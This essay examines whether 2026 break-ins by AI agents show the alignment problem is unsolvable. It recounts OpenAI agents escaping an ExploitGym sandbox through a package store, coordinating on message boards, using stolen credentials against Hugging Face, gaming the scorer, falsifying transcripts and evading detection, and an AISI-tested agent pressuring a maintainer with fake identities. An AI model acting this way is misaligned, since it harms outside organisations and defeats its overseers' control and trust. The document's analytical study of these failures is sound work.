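# Do break-ins by AI agents show that the alignment problem is unsolvable?

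## The claim and the terms it uses

In 2026 a series of break-ins by AI systems raised the question of whether the alignment problem can be solved. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to Chua (2026), in *Is AI getting out of control?*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later counted more than 1,200 agents involved, about 700 of them as direct participants.

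Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that no earlier attack of this kind by an autonomous AI system was publicly known. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, soon went through its own records and found that its models had also broken into three outside organisations. Some people conclude from such events that nobody will ever align AI. That is a much stronger claim than "alignment is hard" or "OpenAI was careless", and it needs a different kind of support.

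### Agents, sandboxes and rewards

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code or browse the web, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may read the files, try a change, run the program, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times, without anyone looking at the individual steps.

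Because agents act, developers usually test them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written about such confinement since 2012, compared this on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) to the way researchers study a computer virus. They run it on a virtual machine with no internet connection and watch what goes in and what comes out. He thinks a sandbox is never fully secure if people inspect what comes out, because a sufficiently capable system could use its outputs to manipulate them.

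Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to favour whatever it did in high-scoring attempts. The procedure cannot separate behaviour the developers wanted from behaviour that merely came along with a high score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from July, mentions a harmless case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would silently open a calculator and add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had reinforced calculator use.

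Reward hacking, which means getting a high score or reward by a route the designers did not intend, is less harmless. For example, a programming agent that earns reward for each test its program passes can get the same score by writing a good program or by rewriting the tests. Stealing the answers to a cybersecurity test is another example. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the standard explanation of why designers can't simply write a better score: the formula would have to include every goal, exception and caveat with the correct weight, and people cannot list them all or even know which ones are right.

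People use the term "alignment" in different ways. After the incident, OpenAI described it as "the work of making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", in a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment in remarks quoted in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when it meets a situation nobody prepared it for. When Pachocki speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment, and he wants it to hold whether or not the system believes humans are supervising it.

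The distinction matters for the break-ins because an agent that steals an answer key to pass a test does fairly well on goal alignment. The definition at the head of this section is stricter than goal alignment, because it includes the limits that people set, but less strict than Pachocki's ideal, which extends to integrity and love for humanity. It also includes the word "reliably", and much of the disagreement over impossibility depends on whether that means "very rarely fails" or "never fails".

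### Aims, instructions and barriers

Public discussion of the attack often confuses a system's aim, its instructions and the barriers around it. "Aim" can mean the outcome that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change or obstacles appear, so the word need not imply an inner life. Instructions are the words that developers and users give the system. Barriers are the sandbox, passwords and network rules that physically prevent it from doing certain things.

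A bank has the same three things to think about with its staff: what a clerk wants, what the rules forbid, and what the safe prevents. It doesn't need a locked safe to stop a clerk who has no wish to steal. But a good safe may be all that stops a clerk who wants to steal despite the rules, so an auditor who finds the money in place learns little about what the clerk wants.

At first, outsiders had to guess what instructions the agents in the Hugging Face case had been given. Astral Codex Ten assumed in July that OpenAI's prompt had no line against hacking other companies, and granted that in some sense the AI was "only doing what it was told". The post did not accept this as a defence. In the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, and it too is following its instructions. METR's findings, which came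 out in August, weaken the defence further. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), agents noted in writing that the user had authorised only the test's own target and not Hugging Face's systems, yet the attack went ahead. Whatever the prompt's exact wording, some agents had correctly identified the limit, but the group still tended to exceed it.

The barriers that contain the agents are a separate matter from the agents' aims. Some experts thought that OpenAI had botched its test environment, and a perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without changing those aims. But agents that kept to their authorisation would have done no damage even in an insecure sandbox. A break-in of this sort therefore requires faults in both the sandbox and the agents, and the fact that it happened does not show how much of the blame belongs to each.

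### Who has drawn the conclusion

Few people have said outright that the incidents prove alignment is impossible. Those who argue most clearly that it is impossible already thought so before July 2026, and they give other reasons.

Yampolskiy is the most prominent proponent. In an interview recorded on 1 September, Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, asked him whether the attack was an important first glimpse of what might be possible. Yampolskiy replied that he and his colleagues had published in 2012 on how AI would escape from any confinement, and that the attack was "just evidence" that they had been right. His argument for impossibility is older and more general. He said he spent almost a decade working through the tools that control would require, such as predicting what a system will do and understanding how it reaches decisions, and found each of them impossible. He compares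 controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. It would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however far the system improves itself and whoever tampers with it.

The 2012 prediction was about barriers, so its success is evidence against sandboxes but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can shape a system's aims. Yampolskiy's standard is also extreme, because he counts a single slip at any time in the future as failure. He would answer that this is the right standard for something far more intelligent than all of humanity, and he limits his claim to general superintelligence. He doesn't object to narrow systems, even superhuman ones, and gives protein folding as an example of what to build. OpenAI's agents were neither narrow tools of that kind nor smarter than all humans combined.

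He also said that he knows of no proposed mechanism for controlling superintelligence that could scale, only guardrails that block certain words and topics. If he is right, this is a serious problem with the state of research, but it concerns only what people have proposed so far. He says some colleagues reply that everyone already knows no software is safe, and others that they will use AI to help make AI safe when the time comes. He regards neither reply as a counterargument.

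The philosopher Marcus Arvan made the strong claim in print well before the break-ins. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in early 2025, he called alignment "a fool's errand" and wrote that safety researchers were attempting the impossible. He began with chatbots that had misbehaved, including Google's Gemini, which had told a user to die. To argue that alignment is impossible, he relied on a formal argument about scale from a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. Much as in Yampolskiy's case, the misbehaviour is an illustration and the conclusion depends on the formal argument.

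Russell became associated with the claim in early October through a headline in The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra prompted the article. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the company's alignment tests, the model deceived more readily than its predecessors and was more likely to overstep its bounds to get a task done. Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time".

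Russell's argument in the interview was narrower than the headline. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) (roughly, "Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible") summarizes it in Ukrainian. Russell called it unattainable to build a machine in perfect alignment with people, one that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He said people suppose that this is the only way to solve the problem. He first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, and he thinks it is a mistake to see alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

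Stuart Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person specifies an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This worked well enough in the laboratory. A robot that can only roll along corridors can safely take orders such as "go to the lift", because people can foresee nearly everything that might follow. With powerful systems in the open world, the standard model leads to the King Midas problem, named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and family. If nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly, the standard model eventually fails.

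This is an impossibility claim about one way of building AI. Russell has long had another in mind, in which the machine has no fixed objective of its own and must keep learning what people prefer. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has believed since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would reduce the risk. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he responded to the objection that humanity has no single set of values to align with by saying that this is "far from impossible to handle". In the October interview he also called for compulsory state certification of AI models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft. This suggests he thinks some models could be certified.

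Others have come close to the pessimistic view without adopting it. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI will be harder to control as it becomes smarter. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that AIs' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them and not human well-being, but he limited this claim to "at present". The New York Times ran an interview with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) under a title that sounds final, but CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) describes its subject as the recent incidents and concerns about whether companies can safely monitor and control more capable models. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that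 Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. These statements are about recklessness and risk, and neither implies that the alignment problem has no solution.

Nate Soares co-wrote a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he described the attack as "GPT's first felony". Yet even he told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that alignment is ultimately an engineering challenge, which means that people can solve it, though he thinks they lack time.

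Other people looked at the same events and saw a more ordinary fault, which puts them further from the strong claim. Philip Torr of Oxford told Scientific American that the attack showed "the problem of misspecified goals". In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted evolving rules of best practice, including working sandboxes and monitoring, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejected the "gone rogue" story as a distraction from the real problem.

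### The argument in numbered steps

Since hardly anyone has written out the inference from break-ins to impossibility, its steps are easy to miss. In full it needs at least these premises:

1. AI agents with legitimate tasks broke into outside computer systems.
2. This was a failure of alignment, and not only of the barriers around the agents.
3. The cause of the failure is present in any sufficiently capable agent.
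4. No method can remove that cause.

Therefore aligned AI is infeasible, at least for sufficiently capable agents.

Premise 1 is largely documented, although the word "legitimate" needs qualifying. According to the first accounts, the break-ins happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two OpenAI researchers then told the Black Hat security conference in August that the models had begun hacking the company's internal systems during training, and Gravestein (2026) adds in *The Great Misalignment* that OpenAI had accidentally set them impossible tasks. OpenAI was entitled to set these tasks, but when a task has no honest solution, only a dishonest one can earn the reward, which affects how typical the behaviour can be taken to be. Premise 2 is a judgement about the events, and investigators can test it against the agents' logs, their instructions and the state of the sandbox.

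Premise 3 goes beyond the incidents. The best case for it in the commentary on the attack is a causal account in Astral Codex Ten. According to this account, early language models learned mainly to predict text, which in practice meant imitating people. Companies wanted agents that could finish complex work, so they added training on tasks such as coding and hacking, which instils goals based on success. A model trained this way tends to pursue success at its current task, repeat the sorts of action that succeeded before, and acquire capabilities that make success more likely in general. If the account is true, these tendencies should appear wherever developers train agents this way. But break-ins by such agents, however many there are, cannot show whether every capable agent must be trained this way.

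Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it covers methods nobody has invented yet. Someone can accept something close to premise 3 and still reject premise 4. NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* reports the view of Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means "unless explicitly trained otherwise". That exception leaves room for a remedy, but he sees a commercial obstacle, because competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

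The incidents can directly support only premises 1 and 2, because they involve particular agents that particular companies trained with the methods of 2026. Premises 3 and 4 are about every capable agent and every possible method.

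## What the agents did

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team of outside investigators have each published an account of the July attack. Each saw a different part of it. OpenAI had its own security logs and the agents' written reasoning, and Hugging Face had the traces the intruders left. The investigators had a large collection of transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did during a run. The accounts agree on the main events, which began two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

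### The test and its conditions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a target program with a particular vulnerability and had to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' instructions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40% of the targets impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability.

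OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages. OpenAI says in its technical report that it chose this arrangement to limit contact with outside sites while letting the agents work. But this copy of Artifactory could connect to the internet, and all the agents could connect to it, which gave them a way to reach both the internet and one another.

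OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. The agents also lacked the fuller standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and no second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they did not run on these tests.

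About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with weaker safeguards than in the version customers can use. The research model did most of the damage, but the behaviour was not limited to it. One Sol agent also ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

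### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began in training, during office and research tasks as well as hacking exercises. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way round the restriction and tried to reach the internet through the package store. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to leave a file there.

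Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It worked out that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the package store was serving as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install software, and the same login let them leave messages without any hacking.

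By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package store, partly by using information from the board. Some had also begun to use Hugging Face accounts. One searched for a missing file using a login token that somebody had already exposed publicly, and others used exposed tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the repository to the July attack.

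An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store. The company had another chance to act the next day, when a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

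The agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. When staff investigated the next day, they found an administrator account that no human had authorised, along with other signs that agents had taken control. They took the package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other staff had seen the board in May and again in June, so by July the company's problem was more about getting the information to the people who needed it than about detection. According to a New York Times report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, two employees had warned top executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not doing enough about security.

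OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the known routes into the package store, and rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw behind the administrator access. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. But the package store contained other flaws that nobody had found yet, and the research model had been in training while the first message board was in use.

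### From the package store to Hugging Face

On 8 July agents regained access to the internet and found a new way to leave messages in the package store. The main message board began that evening, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages.

On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and gained full control of the machines the sandboxes ran on. One of them then tried to reach the internet, was blocked by OpenAI's network controls and got round them through the package store. An agent also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application hosted CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. The agent searched it for a solution and found nothing useful, but agents later used the application as a base for attacking Hugging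 Face. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

The next day an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. All of them let the holder upload material to Hugging Face as well as read it.

The intrusion started on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential information, including credentials for the live systems that run the company's service. Other agents did the same, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters.

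Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and submitted a draft change to the company's software, but the change was never released. Hugging Face cut off their access the same day.

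By then the attack was much weaker. A large share of the agents, including every central coordinator that the investigators identified, had stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. The investigators do not know why, so the fall in activity does not show that the agents had reconsidered or that anyone had yet stopped them.

OpenAI (2026) described the operation in its July disclosure as a theft of test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

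### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its security system uses a language model to sort through warning signs, and a combination of these signs revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify the model or the company behind it. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

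The company also used AI to work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours with its help, when it would usually take days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and some of them were still active inside its network. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. In a separate run, agents based on another unreleased model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package store.

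A security alert that day finally prompted a full investigation. OpenAI's staff saw no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI shut down the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It announced its involvement on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

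On 28 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, as well as a few accounts during other tests. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research released their independent findings the same day.

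### How large the attack was

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack in late July. It grouped about 17,600 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July into about 6,280 clusters, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day by far was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

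Each of the 17,600 actions was a small automated step, not a separate break-in. The total includes 3,779 actions on 9 July, when agents were still escaping from OpenAI's environment and setting up the means to control an attack. Hugging Face estimated that the intruders spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of whom joined the attack. Between 8 and 13 July, the 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. By the afternoon of 11 July, the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the board's traffic.

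Each agent in this count is one run of a model on one task. Most of the 700 participants were copies of one model, and the rest were copies of a second. They all took the same test and read the same messages, so as evidence about AI systems in general, they are much closer to one large observation than to 700 independent ones.

The 700 agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in these experiments, but only a small minority used the board, and most of those joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. A few refused. Overall participation may have been low partly because many agents never came across the board, so the agents that didn't join can't all be counted as behaving well.

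The investigators also found signs that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained such falsifications. All the falsifications the investigators noticed were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

On 25 September, researchers at Parse published a reconstruction of the attack. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, they found that agents had created nearly a million shortened web links, tried to use another AI model to pass a robot-detection test, and tried to read private messages on Hugging Face's Slack. Some of these attempts may have failed, according to the database. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

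### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI had responded properly. The investigators therefore independently confirmed much of what happened during the attack, but the account of the two months before it and the week after it rests largely on OpenAI's word.

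The investigators could not run the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the model had done in July, but they could not test whether it would do the same under different instructions or on a different task.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody could have read them all in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made a number of mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that they were deliberately lying, but were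 not confident that they would have caught it.

The total number of messages comes from a copy of the message board, which the investigators believe agents had not materially altered. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board during the attack. Descriptions of what the agents wanted are less certain because they depend more on which passages the AI analysts chose and how they interpreted them.

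OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They accepted no payment. They acknowledged that wanting other companies to invite investigators in after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

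### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents had been using DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board since May. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

These agents could already reach the web without escaping from a sandbox, because their task was to look things up online. The researchers who discovered the activity, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), said the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. The agents found a way to post messages anyway, and used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool what they had found.

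The researchers, led by the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, came across the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September. Published counts of the activity range from more than 15,000 edits to about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names that the agents gave themselves over six weeks. Some agents may have used several names, so this is not a reliable count of agents.

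The evidence linking the incident to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the users had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, which settled the main question of who was responsible.

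The agents discussed how to get round OpenAI's restrictions and how to avoid detection. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, they made backups. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered this to be attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. He also pointed out that the agents had not been taking a cybersecurity test. This makes the case important despite its smaller consequences, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to hack anything.

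Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged one. The company has also said that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that attack.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more websites and that researchers believed they were separate from those in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had connected most of the new sites to a particular company. At that point, OpenAI had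 acknowledged only the German wiki.

### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in late July. The institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, as in OpenAI's tests. Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

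AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

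In the most serious case, this agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

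One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. So OpenAI's agents were not the only ones to collaborate without permission when their developers or testers expected them to work alone.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. The agents had not escaped from their sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. No one had specifically told them not to approach real people online. The institute found that mistakes in the setup had led some agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. It could not say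 for certain when the agents had realised their targets were real.

This is a weaker example of a containment failure than the Hugging Face attack, since the internet connection was intentional. But it is stronger evidence that the behaviour was not confined to one company's models, because Mythos 5 came from a different developer and a different organisation ran the test.

### Cases with less evidence

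Three break-ins by Anthropic's agents are further evidence that the problem extended beyond OpenAI. The company found them because it went back and looked, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard people have searched.

In September the AI Incident Database added an entry for reports that OpenAI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. If the reports are correct, the agents' actions affected OpenAI's own users, unlike the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI says did not affect customer data.

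An attack in May on RubyGems, a public store of software packages for the programming language Ruby, is harder to classify. Attackers published hundreds of malicious packages over two days, and the service stopped accepting new users. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* said the attack targeted the service's engineers and staff but did not attribute it to an AI company's agents. Based on that report alone, the attack is not evidence of unauthorised behaviour by AI.

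| Date (2026) | Developer | Assigned task | What agents accessed | Test or deployment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Training tasks, including a spreadsheet and a task needing a protein database | Internal package store, internet, exposed Hugging Face accounts | Training | An internal OpenAI team |
| May to June | OpenAI | Looking up information on the web | DSEwiki, where agents posted without permission | Training or testing | Outside researchers published it; OpenAI reportedly knew earlier |
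| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym | Administrator controls of the package store | Test | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym | Hugging Face servers, credentials and private data; a Modal customer's application; accounts on other services | Test | Hugging Face |
| 13 to 19 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests | OpenAI research cluster and cloud credentials | Test | OpenAI's security monitoring |
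| 25 to 28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI ran the test) | Cybersecurity challenge | GitHub and other online services, used to target real people and projects | Test | AISI's security team |
| Found after the July attack | Anthropic | — | Three outside organisations | — | Anthropic, in a search of its records |

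## What kind of failure it was

Premise 2 is that the break-ins were a failure of alignment, and not only of the barriers around the agents. The Hugging Face attack is the best case for testing this, because outside investigators could read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. Several things went wrong at once, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of failure.

A specification failure means that the task, score or reward does not capture what people wanted. A failure of learned disposition means that training has left a model with a lasting tendency that its developers do not want and that appears in many tasks. A containment failure means that the barriers around a system failed, whatever the system was trying to do. An organisational failure means that a company did not prevent harm even though its people knew enough to prevent it, or could easily have found out. The first two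 kinds of failure affect what an agent pursues, and the other two affect how much damage it can do.

### Tasks without an honest solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's 22% is the share of tasks left unsolved, some of which may be solvable. Even so, it is lower than the 30 to 40% that ExploitGym's creators believe to be impossible by the intended route. One possible reason for the gap is that the written instructions restricted agents to one vulnerability, but OpenAI's scorer only checked whether an agent had submitted the right flag. That is a serious flaw in a test of hacking skill, because a model can score as well by cheating as by hacking.

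OpenAI also allowed agents very different amounts of reasoning on a task, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to find and use the board. Perhaps long effort on a hopeless task makes an agent more willing to break rules, or perhaps these agents had more time to come across the board. The participation rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

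Impossible tasks helped to start the trouble, but they don't fully explain it, because an agent with an impossible task can stop and report failure. In the British government's test, some agents also misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Habits from training

In July Astral Codex Ten called the attack a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend. A month later OpenAI published evidence of how such a tendency could have formed. It had used AI monitors to search the written reasoning and actions from past training runs for similar behaviour.

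One agent in training had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, then duplicated the program and earned a reward for it. OpenAI quotes its reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed, and used that control to change the time. It too earned a reward. In both cases, training made the model more likely to search for weaknesses the next time a task got difficult.

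OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same overall rate, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The company thinks the communication grew out of legitimate training, in which agents learned to divide work through an official collaboration tool.

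A rise over one training run is weaker evidence of causation than a controlled experiment, and nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that was never rewarded for cheating. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed. Still, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate evidence against its own methods, and the habits it describes closely match what the agents did in July.

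Developers cannot easily forbid every shortcut. OpenAI points out that people often want an intelligent agent to find a quicker way, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. It also says that its training runs are so large, and its infrastructure so prone to small faults, that it can't easily ensure every task is solvable in the intended way. So it can't count on removing the situations in which cheating is rewarded.

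### Barriers and warnings

The containment failure is the least disputed of the four. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that OpenAI's account left him with many questions about who had designed the sandbox. He said the agents' access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores material from outside, was "entirely unnecessary".

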